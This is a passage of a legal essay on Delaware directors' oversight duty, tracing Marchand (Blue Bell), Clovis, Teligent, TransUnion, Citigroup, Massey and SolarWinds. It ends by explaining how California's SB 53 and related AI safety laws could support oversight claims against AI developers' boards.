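In practice, though, *Marchand* made the test easier to fail. Holland wrote in *Stone* that, to be liable, directors must have failed to implement "any" reporting system. Read literally, this would protect a board that had good financial reports but no information about safety. After *Marchand*, the board of a company with a mission-critical risk needs a system that covers that risk.

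A stockholder can also prove bad faith more easily when the risk is central to the company, because the board is less likely to have simply forgotten about it. *Stone* requires directors to have known that they were neglecting their duties, but Strine wrote very little about what Blue Bell's directors knew. He inferred from the missing system that they had "consciously failed" to try. That inference is reasonable because directors of an ice-cream company could hardly have failed to realise that they should hear about contamination, whereas they might easily have overlooked, say, the security of the company's pension records.

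The idea of mission-critical risk is harder to apply to a company with many products. A group might earn 60% of its revenue from garden furniture, 35% from paint and 5% from yoghurt. If the test is what the business depends on, yoghurt is a minor matter, since the group could close the dairy and carry on. But contaminated yoghurt could kill people, and food law applies to the dairy just as it did to Blue Bell. Strine refers both to the company's "business operation", which suggests a test of commercial importance, and to "consumer safety", which suggests a test of potential harm.

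The opinion offers such a company some guidance. Strine referred to central compliance "risks" in the plural, so a company can have more than one. He also quoted Allen's remark that directors cannot be expected to have detailed information about every part of a large business. The group's board would be wise to require regular reports on the dairy's safety, because a reporting rule costs little and a death could damage every product sold under the same name. Judges have since treated a drug trial as mission-critical at Clovis, which depended on one promising drug, and aircraft safety as mission-critical at Boeing, which makes many products.

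Marchand sued the directors of Blue Bell's holding company, whose only assets were its stakes in the ice-cream business. Slights treated the whole group as a single business when he analysed the complaint, and Strine approved. Neither ruled on how far a parent company's directors must oversee a subsidiary that someone else manages.

### The trial

After the 2019 decision, the case took nearly seven more years to reach trial. A special litigation committee, a group of directors who can take over a derivative suit, investigated the outbreak. According to Bloomberg Government, it decided that the company should pursue the claims itself, but in 2024 it handed them back. Marchand had died in 2022, so his estate took over. Blue Bell then argued that a $60 million settlement of a related lawsuit in 2020 had already resolved the claims. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Set to Face Persistent Outbreak Claims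 in Delaware* (2025) reported that Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook rejected this argument in December 2025, noting that the company had waited more than five years to raise it.

The Meta trial of July 2025 ended in a settlement on its second day, according to Bloomberg Government's *This Week in Chancery Court*. The settlement was for $190 million. Insurers often fund such settlements, but Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) called Blue Bell's insurance "skimpy".

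The trial opened on 24 February 2026 and finished in late March with expert witnesses. The estate pursued both of Marchand's original claims, against the officers and against the directors. The company argued that the estate could not prove either.

In his defence, Kruse testified that Blue Bell's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports from the plants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026). He said that staff and production meetings took place twice a week, that the board met every month and kept detailed minutes, and that any manager could walk into his office with a concern.

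Most of this describes how information reached Kruse, who was already receiving the inspection results. The other directors could have got such information only from board meetings, and the claim that the minutes were detailed may hurt the defence. If the secretary wrote down training grants and an oven overhaul, it is hard to believe the same person left out a discussion of listeria. The directors can still testify that they discussed food safety more often than the minutes suggest, and Cook is free to believe them because he no longer has to draw inferences in the estate's favour, as Strine had to.

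The most damaging testimony was about the managers. Andy Kollman, now vice president of operations, ran quality control during the outbreak. He testified that Blue Bell found possible listeria in its ice cream in 2011, and that the chief executive at the time stopped further testing and put the products on sale, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026). Kollman had begun testing finished products for dangerous bacteria because the US Army, an important customer, had complained about high coliform levels.

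Cook returned to the Army's complaints several times. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Executive Grilled on US Army’s Sanitation Concerns* (2026) reported that during the trial he pressed Blue Bell's leaders on when they had learned that dangerous bacteria might be growing in the plants and what they had done about it. The defence maintained that managers had seen no connection between coliforms and dangerous bacteria, but then it is unclear why complaints about coliforms led the company to test for dangerous bacteria. Cook called this "extraordinary tension in the evidence", according to KWHI's *Judge Challenges Blue Bell’s Defense in Shareholder Lawsuit* (August 2026).

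Cook had not ruled when the local radio station KWHI published that report, and the case still appears to be undecided. He has to determine whether Blue Bell's board had any system for hearing about food safety and, if not, whether the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. A director from outside the industry might say that the audits sounded reassuring and the monthly reports seemed to cover everything important. If Cook believes that, he may find that the director was careless but did not act in bad faith.

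The estate must also connect the directors' failure to the company's losses. Strine thought Blue Bell might have corrected the faults in its plants if managers had been required to report on safety. Kollman's testimony complicates this, because a chief executive who would stop a test for listeria might also have kept the results out of a quarterly report to the board. A rule requiring the laboratory or the auditor to report directly to the board would have been harder to get around. The estate's lawyers argued that managers had too much authority to decide what the board needed to know, which suggests they blame the directors' ignorance on the lack of such a rule.

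Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors "highly probable", although their testimony had raised doubts about whether the company had a reporting system at all. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, suggested to Bloomberg Government that the court could use the case to explain what the oversight duty requires while setting the standard at "such an extreme level that it has no real bite". Delaware has a commercial reason to be cautious because companies that dislike its law can move to Nevada or Texas.

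The claim against Kruse and Bridges as officers is easier to prove because it covers the duty of care as well as loyalty, so gross negligence would be enough. The evidence that managers knew about the contamination and did not tell the board counts directly against both officers. It also supports the charge that the other directors had no reporting system, but it helps their defence that they did not know anything was wrong. Cook could therefore hold the officers liable and clear the rest of the board.

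## Red flags in Clovis and later cases

In *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Slights (2019) allowed a red-flag claim to proceed against the directors of Clovis Oncology, a company developing cancer drugs. Less than four months earlier, the Delaware Supreme Court had reversed his ruling for Blue Bell's board in *Marchand*. Clovis's directors heard about their main risk at every meeting, whereas Blue Bell's directors, according to the complaint, heard almost nothing about listeria.

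### The response rate at Clovis

Slights was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he took the facts from the stockholders' complaint. In early 2014 Clovis had three drugs in development and none on the market. The most promising was rociletinib, or Roci, for a type of lung cancer that had no approved targeted treatment. Clovis hoped to enter a market worth an estimated $3 billion a year, but AstraZeneca was testing a rival drug, Tagrisso.

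Before a company tests a drug on patients, it must agree with the FDA on a trial protocol, which sets out how it will run the trial and measure success. Clovis chose a protocol that used RECIST, the most common criteria for judging whether a cancer drug shrinks tumours. The key measure was the response rate, the percentage of patients whose tumours shrank by a meaningful amount. Under RECIST, shrinkage counted only if a later scan confirmed it. If 60 out of 100 patients had smaller tumours on one scan but only 40 still did on the next, the response rate would be 40%.

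Clovis's real numbers were similar. Managers presented a rate of about 60% at a medical conference in May 2014. According to a later settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the confirmed rate was 40%. For the next year and a half, Clovis kept publishing rates near 60%, often labeled "per RECIST", while the directors received reports that did not match those rates.

| Period | What the directors saw | What Clovis told investors or doctors |
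|---|---|---|
| June to August 2014 | 58%, with a forecast that it would improve as patients had their second and third scans | 58% |
| Autumn 2014 | 63%, partly unconfirmed, beside a confirmed 70% for Tagrisso | "Similar" rates for the two drugs, then 67% for Roci |
| December 2014 to February 2015 | A forecast of less than 60%, possibly less than 50%, by mid-March | The earlier rates again, in the annual report |
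| April 2015 | Between 37.1% and 53.3%, depending on the group of patients | 59%, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* |
| October to November 2015 | 46%, with a label showing that it included unconfirmed responses | 60% |

The directors had also read in 2014 that only 80% of unconfirmed responses were later confirmed. They knew from an April 2014 report that 6.2% of patients had severe QT prolongation, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm, yet the company kept describing Roci's side effects as "manageable".

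In June 2015 managers received nearly final data showing a rate of 45.1% at one dose. Patrick Mahaffy, the chief executive, wrote to a colleague that this "[s]eems worrying", and three days later the chief medical officer resigned. The final figure, on 7 July, was 42%. A week later, Clovis raised more than $316 million by selling new shares. Every director signed the prospectus, which gave the rate as 60%. Slights says the June and July figures went to managers, so they are weaker evidence against the outside directors than the slides in the table.

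In November 2015 the FDA told Clovis that it would count only confirmed responses. Clovis then announced that the confirmed rate might be as low as 28–34%. Its shares fell 70%, wiping out more than $1 billion of market value. They fell another 17% the following April, when the FDA delayed its decision. In May 2016 Clovis withdrew its application. It later settled an investor suit for $142 million in cash and stock and paid the SEC a $20 million penalty.

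### How the court inferred that the directors knew

The stockholders brought both kinds of oversight claim, but their complaint undermined the reporting-system claim. They alleged that a board committee was in charge of compliance with FDA rules and that the board received detailed reports on the trial at every meeting. The same facts helped the red-flag claim because they showed what the directors had seen.

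Slights next asked how visible a warning has to be. Under earlier cases, a red flag counted only if someone waved it in the directors' faces or a "careful observer" would see it. He read *Marchand* to require more vigilance from boards where regulations govern a mission-critical operation, and concluded that a careful observer pays close attention to those regulations. A note about unconfirmed scans might pass for a technical detail at a company with 50 drugs, but Clovis's future depended on Roci, whose approval depended on the trial.

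Slights also had to connect the response rate to the law. RECIST is a scientific standard, and Clovis could have chosen another, but once it had written RECIST into the protocol, the FDA would not approve the drug unless the company followed it. Slights therefore treated the inflated rate as a breach of both the protocol and "associated FDA regulations".

The hardest step was showing that the directors understood what they were reading. They argued that nothing in the complaint suggested they had grasped such "highly technical detail". Slights answered that the board "was comprised of experts" and that people in the pharmaceutical industry know RECIST well. It is reasonable to infer from this that the directors knew the rule too.

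Slights relied on the directors' biographies for this. Keith Flaherty taught medicine at Harvard and had led many trials of new therapies. James Blair had sat on the boards of more than 40 life-science companies, and Ginger Graham had run a biopharmaceutical company. Slights listed a background in medicine, pharmaceuticals or health-care investment for eight of the nine directors.

He had other grounds for the inference. The complaint described the rule as simple. Managers had labelled Roci's rate "Unconfirmed" on some slides and Tagrisso's "Confirmed" on another. Clovis had relied on the response rate to raise money, and the directors knew that doctors would use it to decide whether to prescribe the drug. Together these facts make the inference strong, at least for Flaherty. It is weaker for the investors on the board, because someone can finance drug companies for decades without learning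 how scans are scored. Slights reasoned about the board as a group, which was enough at this stage because the stockholders had to disqualify only a majority of the directors.

He was less careful about the standard, writing in a footnote that the directors "did understand (or should have understood)" that the company was reporting the rate wrongly. Under *Stone*, a director who should have understood but did not has not acted in bad faith. Expertise can count against a director because it makes actual understanding easier to infer. But a layperson who saw "Unconfirmed" beside one drug and "Confirmed" beside its rival would also have had reason to ask why.

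The directors offered an innocent explanation, that the FDA accepted unconfirmed responses as interim results because Roci was on a fast track to approval. An October 2015 board report gave them some support, because in it managers wrote that they would "cite the unconfirmed" rate of about 46% in the application. Slights thought this might mean that the FDA had agreed, or that it had not noticed. He could not choose between these readings before trial, and he refused to let the company contradict the complaint with documents it had selected itself.

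The stockholders also accused three directors and the finance chief of selling shares on inside information. Slights dismissed that claim because the directors had kept at least 96% of their holdings and lost money along with the other stockholders. This is somewhat in tension with the red-flag claim, since directors who knew the published rate was false might have been expected to sell. They may have believed that the drug worked anyway, which would explain why they kept their shares but would not excuse them for letting the company publish the wrong number.

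### The parts of a red-flag claim

A stockholder who sues over a red flag has to show four things:

1. The warning reached the directors.
2. It signalled that the company was breaking the law or was about to suffer serious harm.
3. It was connected to the loss for which the stockholder is suing.
4. The directors consciously ignored it.

Causation may have been the weakest part of the stockholders' case in *Clovis*. Slights warned that proving it would be "challenging", because Roci might not have worked whatever the board did. Some of the $1 billion fall in market value was arguably never a real loss, since accurate figures would have kept the shares from rising so high. The SEC penalty and the investor settlement are easier to trace to the false figures. In December 2015, managers told the board about several other breaches of the protocol, but the shares had collapsed a month earlier, so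 the directors could not have used that warning to prevent the collapse.

A warning must also be serious enough to support liability. Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Emphasizes the High Burden of Pleading Oversight Claim* (2024) quotes a ruling about the credit-reporting company TransUnion that limits liability to "legal violations so obvious and material that disregarding them amounts to bad faith". On that reading, a warning of serious harm might not be enough if no law was broken. Weaker warnings, which Zurn called "yellow flags" in the 2026 Boeing decision, are not enough either.

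The best evidence stockholders can have that a warning reached the board is a document the directors signed. In *Teamsters Local 443 v. Chou*, a 2020 case about a drug distributor, the warnings were a former employee's lawsuit and a Justice Department subpoena. The company had disclosed both in SEC filings, so the judge could infer that the board knew about them. Receipt is harder to prove when the warning comes from managers who have softened it.

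### Teligent's managers and the FDA letters

Teligent made generic creams and injectable drugs in New Jersey. In September 2016 FDA inspectors arrived unannounced and listed five suspected violations at its main laboratory. The board met less than a week later. Before the meeting Jason Grenfell-Gardner, the chief executive, suggested adding a slide about the inspection. Stephen Richardson, the chief scientific officer, replied that "my view is no" and that the two of them needed to "be aligned on what we say". Neither the minutes nor the slides mention the inspection.

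Later inspections had worse results, with the FDA listing six suspected violations in 2017, ten in 2019 and 15 in 2021. In April 2019, before another inspection, Grenfell-Gardner and a plant manager discussed closing off part of the plant. The manager wrote, "We don't have enough lipstick for that pig." That November, the FDA sent a warning letter calling Teligent's products "adulterated". Teligent filed for bankruptcy in October 2021.

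The manager's email came to light because the plaintiff was the company itself. A bankruptcy administrator had taken over a stockholder's suit and could read the managers' correspondence, which stockholders can now rarely get under section 220. The administrator also did not have to show demand futility, so the claims only had to meet the easier test of whether recovery was reasonably conceivable.

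In *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* (2025), McCormick, the chief judge of the Court of Chancery, allowed the reporting-system claim against the directors to proceed. No committee dealt with FDA compliance, no rule required managers to report on it, and the minutes of 30 audit committee meetings never mention it. She called this "about as close to an utter failure as it gets".

McCormick dismissed the red-flag claim against the same directors, even under the easier test. The minutes first show the board hearing about the FDA's concerns in November 2017, when Grenfell-Gardner mentioned a recent inspection and said he expected no harm to future approvals. The complaint also alleged that the board learned of the 2019 inspection findings and the warning letter, but it identified no detailed report to the directors. She asked of the letters, "Did the flag look red? Was it waved in front of the Board?"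 She thought the directors had probably not understood how serious the problem was.

Part of her evidence was that the public filings Teligent's board had authorised omitted the problem. In *Clovis*, misleading filings had counted against the directors because the slides showed that they had seen the true position before they signed. No such slides had turned up at Teligent, so the filings suggested that the directors were as badly informed as investors. Treating the two cases differently is reasonable, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on what managers chose to write down for the board. A regulator's letter calling a company's drugs adulterated is alarming however a chief executive introduces it, and a judge could have inferred that at least one director asked to read it.

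McCormick observed that the two kinds of claim often undermine each other. Evidence that warnings reached the board suggests that a reporting system existed, and evidence that no system existed makes it harder to believe that warnings reached the board. But directors cannot avoid both claims by keeping themselves ignorant, because that ignorance supports the reporting-system claim.

The red-flag claim survived against Grenfell-Gardner and Richardson as officers. They knew about the FDA's findings, compliance was part of their jobs, and they allegedly failed to tell the board. The finance chief had allegedly hidden the cost of a consultant. McCormick dismissed the claim against him because FDA compliance was not his area and it was unclear what harm his silence had caused. She also dismissed a claim that the officers had been grossly negligent, ruling that an oversight claim requires bad faith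 even against an officer. If Cook follows her in the Blue Bell case and treats the claim against Kruse and Bridges as an oversight claim, gross negligence will not be enough.

The Teligent case was still pending in August 2026, when the Delaware Court of Chancery considered the defendants' request for permission to seek judgment without a trial (*Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, 2026).

### What counts as a response

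Warnings had reached TransUnion's directors. In January 2017 the company agreed to a consent order with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer finance, which had found its advertising deceptive. TransUnion had to pay $13.9 million to customers and a $3 million penalty. It also had to state clearly that lenders probably did not use the credit scores it sold, and to get customers' express consent before billing them at the end of a trial period.

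TransUnion paid promptly and stopped offering trials on its own website. In June 2017, it sent the CFPB a plan for the remaining changes and waited for the regulator to say it had no objection, which the regulator never did. The general counsel told the board that the company did not have to make the proposed changes until it received that response. TransUnion's outside lawyer, a former CFPB enforcement attorney who had negotiated the order for the company, gave similar advice.

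In May 2019 the CFPB wrote that TransUnion might be violating the order. Some advertisements lacked the required text, one heading was less than twice the size of the words below it, and an offer on another website had no box for customers to tick. Managers reported to the board and its audit and compliance committee throughout the dispute. The company set up a group of senior staff to carry out the order, and in August 2021 the committee endorsed a revised plan. The CFPB sued anyway in April 2022, and a federal judge rejected the argument that TransUnion could ignore the order's terms until the CFPB approved its plan.

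In *In re TransUnion Derivative Stockholder Litigation*, the stockholders argued that the directors knew the regulator considered the company in breach and chose profit over compliance. Will (2024) dismissed the suit. "Imperfect compliance is not bad faith," she wrote, describing the dispute as one over "minor interpretive differences" about matters such as font size. McCarter & English's *The Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Derivative Shareholder Lawsuit* notes that the board had a system for monitoring compliance and had reviewed the proposed remedies, which was enough to show good faith.

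The stockholders also used the same facts to bring a separate claim, based on *Massey*, that the directors had knowingly broken the law. Vice Chancellor Will saw no clear line between this and an ordinary oversight claim. Directors who try in good faith to obey the law are not liable under either label. Her view is less favorable to plaintiffs than that of Rhee, who treats knowing illegality as a distinct theory.

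According to Dechert, steps towards compliance can defeat an oversight claim even if they are "inadequate, delayed or misguided". This is because the plaintiff must prove bad faith, and a director who orders a fix usually wants it to work. If a failed fix were enough for liability, a director who tried would be no better protected than one who did nothing, and judges would be using hindsight to decide what the director had intended. TransUnion's directors relied on advice that a federal judge later rejected. They mistakenly believed that the law allowed the company to wait, which is different from knowingly deciding to break the rules.

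Will had reached a similar result in a 2021 suit against the directors of the hotel company Marriott. Marriott bought its rival Starwood in 2016 and discovered two years later that hackers had been in Starwood's reservation system, exposing the data of up to 500 million guests. The directors had heard about weaknesses in Starwood's security, but managers had said they were dealing with the problems. The stockholders could not show that the board had knowingly let the company break the law or deliberately ignored the weaknesses. In February 2024, Will dismissed a suit over insulin billing at the pharmacy chain Walgreens, again because the complaint did not show bad faith, as A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Derivative Claim For Breach Of Duty* (2024) explains.

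The response at eXp World Holdings, an online estate agency, was different. The complaint alleges that two of eXp's most successful agents drugged and raped other agents at company events from at least 2018. Agents earned a share of the revenue of the people they recruited, directly or indirectly. Both men were below Glenn Sanford, the founder and chairman, in this recruitment chain, so he profited from keeping them.

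In September 2020 a woman's post about being drugged at an event drew hundreds of comments, and seven other women said the same had happened to them. The company ended one accused man's contract but let him keep collecting revenue from his recruits. It kept the other accused man after an ally threatened to leave with about a fifth of the company's agents. In October an eleven-page memorandum describing the assaults reached executives, including Jason Gesing, a director. Twenty women later told their stories to another director, who raised the matter at two board meetings. The board opened an internal investigation but put insiders in charge. According to the complaint, nothing changed until some of the women sued in 2023.

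In January 2026, McCormick allowed the red-flag claim against the directors to proceed in *Los Angeles City Employees’ Retirement System v. Sanford* (2026), along with a claim that Sanford had disloyally covered up the assaults to protect his income. Jarvis reports in *EXp Brass Can't Shake Claims It Ignored Sexual Misconduct* (2026) that McCormick thought the board could be said to have "effectively" done nothing. Akin Gump concludes in *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) that superficial measures may not protect a board, and advises directors to commission independent investigations of credible, serious allegations.

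The ruling may not settle the law on such claims. The D&O Diary's *Del Court Board Failed to Respond to Sexual Misconduct Red Flags* (2026) notes that another Court of Chancery decision, *Credit Glory*, had rejected this type of claim only weeks earlier, and that McCormick seemed to be writing with an appeal in mind. Nearly four months after her decision, eXp announced its move to Texas, according to Bloomberg Government's *Realty Firm Reeling From ‘Rape Culture’ Case DExiting to Texas*.

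Both boards responded, at least formally. TransUnion's directors faced a debatable reading of an order, took legal advice and kept asking how the work was going. At eXp, the allegations were of serious crimes, some of the people deciding how to respond earned money from the accused, and the investigation left the problem in place. A court is therefore likely to look at whether the board responded, who carried out the response and whether the directors checked the results. TransUnion's board might have lost its protection if its lawyers had told it in 2019 that waiting for approval was no longer defensible and the board had kept waiting to save money.

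## Legal compliance, business risk and the AI safety statutes

Blue Bell, Clovis, Teligent and TransUnion all operated under detailed regulations, and their stockholders could identify rules that the company had allegedly broken. Oversight claims rarely advance without such an allegation. Delaware judges enforce the duty to oversee compliance with positive law, meaning binding statutes, regulations and orders. They have not held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk, the chance that a lawful activity turns out badly. This limit on the oversight duty may be the most important one for an AI developer, because until 2026 almost no American law dealt specifically with the catastrophic risks of advanced models.

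### Citigroup's mortgage losses

By late 2007 Citigroup had about $55 billion at stake in subprime mortgages, loans to people with weak credit. About $43 billion of this was in the supposedly safest slices of securities backed by bundles of debt. Citigroup had also sold some securities with a promise to buy them back at the original price. House prices fell and borrowers defaulted. In January 2008 the bank announced a further write-down of $18.1 billion and a quarterly loss of $9.83 billion.

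Stockholders accused the directors of ignoring red flags. In May 2005 the economist Paul Krugman had seen signs of a housing bubble. By early 2007 subprime lenders were going bankrupt, and that July the rating agencies downgraded bonds backed by subprime loans. According to the complaint, most of the directors were financial experts who sat on the board's risk committee, which met 12 times in 2007. The stockholders argued that these directors must have seen the danger and chosen to ignore it.

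Chancellor Chandler dismissed the oversight claims in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009). The warnings the stockholders cited came mostly from public reports about the housing and credit markets, and none suggested that anyone at Citigroup was breaking the law. The stockholders also admitted that the bank had a system for monitoring risk.

Chandler's main reason was that judges are bad at assessing risk after the event. Suppose a bank accepts a 2% chance of a huge loss because the likely profit justifies it. If the loss happens, a judge who knows the result will struggle to tell whether the directors misjudged the odds or were unlucky. Directors who feared paying for such losses themselves would avoid risks that stockholders want the company to take. In a footnote, Chandler asked why a stockholder could not also sue directors for failing to profit from the crash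 if they were liable for failing to foresee it.

He called monitoring business risk "fundamentally different" from watching for fraud and crime. A board may decide how much risk to accept for how much profit, but it may not decide that some fraud is worthwhile. The distinction makes sense, though it leaves oversight claims weakest against failures to monitor business risk, which can cause some of the largest losses.

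Chandler thought a stockholder might succeed in a claim over business risk "under some set of facts", and wrote that directors act in bad faith if they consciously disregard an obligation to stay reasonably informed about the business and its risks. Richards, Layton & Finger, the law firm that had defended the directors, wrote in its *In re Citigroup* (2009) that the ruling recognised a duty to oversee business performance for the first time but made it extraordinarily difficult to enforce.

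### Massey and profitable lawbreaking

Massey Energy, a coal company, had a long record of breaking the law. In 2008 it pleaded guilty to wilful safety violations over a fire that killed two miners. The same year it paid $20 million to settle a federal suit alleging 4,500 violations of its water permits. A jury had awarded $2 million to a safety inspector who said Massey had fired him for reporting hazards. In 2005 Don Blankenship, the chief executive, had told mine managers to ignore any request to do something other than "run coal", such as building ventilation structures. He later said people had misunderstood him.

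A 2008 settlement with stockholders required Massey's board to create a safety committee and receive quarterly reports on compliance. Safety violations nevertheless increased in 2009. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners.

Massey then agreed to merge with a rival, Alpha Natural Resources. Stockholders asked the Court of Chancery to block the merger because the board had not tried to value their oversight claims. Strine (2011) refused in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, but he thought the claims would probably survive a motion to dismiss, despite the board's new committee and its evidence of progress. The stockholders had alleged that the directors knew the violations were continuing and that managers preferred fighting regulators to obeying them.

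"Delaware law does not charter law breakers," Strine wrote. The state allows companies to pursue only lawful business by lawful acts, so directors cannot be loyal to a company while knowingly causing it to seek profit by breaking the law. Massey's directors could not have defended themselves by showing that paying fines was cheaper than ventilating the mines. Strine noted that they could lobby to change a law they disliked, but until it changed they had to try in good faith to make the company comply.

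Strine did not find anyone at Massey liable. He thought the result of a trial was hard to predict, partly because even a chief executive who cared nothing for miners would not want to destroy a valuable mine. In 2017, the Delaware Court of Chancery found in *In re Massey Energy* that the complaint contained a viable oversight claim, but dismissed it before trial because the merger had ended the stockholders' right to sue on Massey's behalf.

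### SolarWinds and the extreme case

SolarWinds sold software called Orion, which companies and government agencies used to manage their computer systems. Orion needed access to those systems to work. Russian hackers broke into the systems SolarWinds used to build the software and hid malicious code in its updates. The attack, discovered in December 2020, affected up to 18,000 customers, including the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. SolarWinds' share price fell almost 40%.

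Two committees of the SolarWinds board were responsible for cybersecurity. One heard a briefing from managers in February 2019 and added the subject to its charter two months later. Another discussion it planned for January 2020 never took place. According to the complaint, neither committee reported to the full board on cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company's stock market listing and the attack, and the full board never discussed it. The company used the password "solarwinds123" until at least November 2019. An outsider alerted its technical staff to the password, but the complaint did not allege that anyone told the directors.

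Cybersecurity was as central to SolarWinds as food safety was to Blue Bell. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), Vice Chancellor Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity is mission-critical for companies providing online services, but he dismissed the suit. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in 2023.

One difference from Blue Bell was that SolarWinds had not broken any law. The stockholders cited SEC guidance, but it concerned what public companies should tell investors about cybersecurity, not how to protect their systems. They also cited a New York Stock Exchange guide, but did not allege that it was binding. Without a legal standard, how much to spend on keeping criminals out was a business decision.

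Glasscock also doubted that the board's conduct was closely enough connected to the loss, because the hackers had committed the crime and SolarWinds was their victim. In *Marchand*, by contrast, the company could have prevented the contamination by following food-safety rules.

Glasscock did not have to decide whether the oversight duty covers business risk, because the claim failed under the ordinary tests. The committees existed and had done some work, and no warning of a specific threat had reached the directors. He called the committees' record "far from ideal", but a "subpar reporting system" is not an utter failure to have one. He observed that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability based solely on a failure to monitor business risk, but added that one could imagine "an extreme hypothetical" in which directors' bad faith would lead to such liability.

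Glasscock did not describe this hypothetical. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, by Jeffrey Saviano and colleagues for Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, suggests that AI could be an example, given how much harm some systems might do. The paper also cites *Bingle* for the idea that a risk can be mission-critical even if it does not arise from positive law. Glasscock did use the term that way, but he left open whether directors can be liable for neglecting such a risk.

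The size of the danger alone would probably not be enough to show bad faith. Citigroup's losses were enormous, and Chandler held that even catastrophic losses do not show misconduct. His remark about staying informed points to a different extreme case. Suppose an AI developer's directors hear that its next model might help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and they agree never to discuss the subject so that no minutes can show what they knew. A court could find bad faith even without a statute, because the directors deliberately kept themselves ignorant of a risk that could destroy the company. If they had instead studied the danger, debated it and decided to release the model, a stockholder would be attacking a business decision, even if the result was dreadful.

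### Losses from other people's wrongdoing

In March 2026 Will took a stricter view of business risk in *Marchner v. Riley*. B. Riley, a financial services company, had helped Brian Kahn, a friend of its founder, take Franchise Group private in 2023. B. Riley invested $216.5 million, and Kahn's investment firm also owed it about $201 million. Months after the deal closed, reports implicated Kahn in a fraud at Prophecy, an unrelated asset manager. Franchise Group later went bankrupt, and B. Riley wrote off about $490 million.

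A stockholder argued that the directors had ignored red flags such as falling forecasts, downgrades of Franchise Group's debt and weak collateral for Kahn's loans. Will dismissed the suit, holding that these were ordinary investment risks, not signs of lawbreaking, and that the fraud had happened at another company, whose compliance B. Riley's board had no duty to monitor. Once the allegations emerged, the audit committee had two law firms investigate whether B. Riley was involved. Sidley's *Bad Investments, Not Bad Faith* concludes that the duty concerns compliance within the company, even if a lot of the company's money depends on someone else's honesty.

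Will wrote that an oversight claim requires directors to have consciously disregarded evidence of lawbreaking "within the corporation". Read literally, this requirement would rule out Glasscock's extreme case. Zurn used broader language in the Boeing ruling that August, asking whether reports had put the board on notice of legal violations or "a risk of serious corporate trauma". But she too held that directors are not liable "merely because a general risk materialized".

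### Laws that bind AI developers

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on the safety of frontier AI (the most advanced models). New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. The European Union's AI Act already covered developers that offer their models in Europe, including American developers.

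| Law | Who it covers | Safety framework | Reporting serious incidents | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations; the framework duty applies to those with annual revenue above $500 million | Must write, publish and follow one | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
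| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, with similar thresholds | Must write, publish and follow one | Within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Must assess and reduce systemic risks; a voluntary code adds a written framework | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

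California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the listed model behaviors, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping the developer's control. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what it does to reduce the danger and how it protects the model from theft. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model.

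The state's attorney general enforces these duties. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists failing to publish a framework and failing to report a critical safety incident among the possible violations. A developer can also violate the law by failing to follow its own framework, which is the most important violation for the oversight duty. The law also protects whistleblowers, who may be able to tell stockholders about records that stockholders could not identify on their own.

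SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 has no such ban, so a developer may lawfully release a dangerous model if its own framework allows it. Legislators also softened SB 53 before passing it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Some kinds of incident now count only if they cause actual harm. Developers must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but these are confidential, so stockholders looking for grounds to investigate will not see them.

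New York legislators first passed a stricter RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that they would amend it to resemble California's law. The RAISE Act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

Under the EU's law, by contrast, developers do not set the standard themselves. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025, under which they write a safety framework and send it to the Commission's AI Office. Signing the code is voluntary, but the legal duties apply to every provider of such models, and the Commission can find a provider's measures inadequate regardless of what the provider promised. The fines are also much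 larger. A developer with worldwide revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

### From a safety framework to an oversight claim

SB 53 gives the stockholders of a large AI developer an argument that they did not have before 2026:

1. By itself, the risk that a model causes a catastrophe may be a business risk, in which case poor oversight of it probably does not make directors liable.
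2. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework breaks the law.
3. Directors must try in good faith to learn of, and respond to, serious violations of law by their company.
4. They can therefore be liable if, in bad faith, they fail to oversee compliance with the framework.

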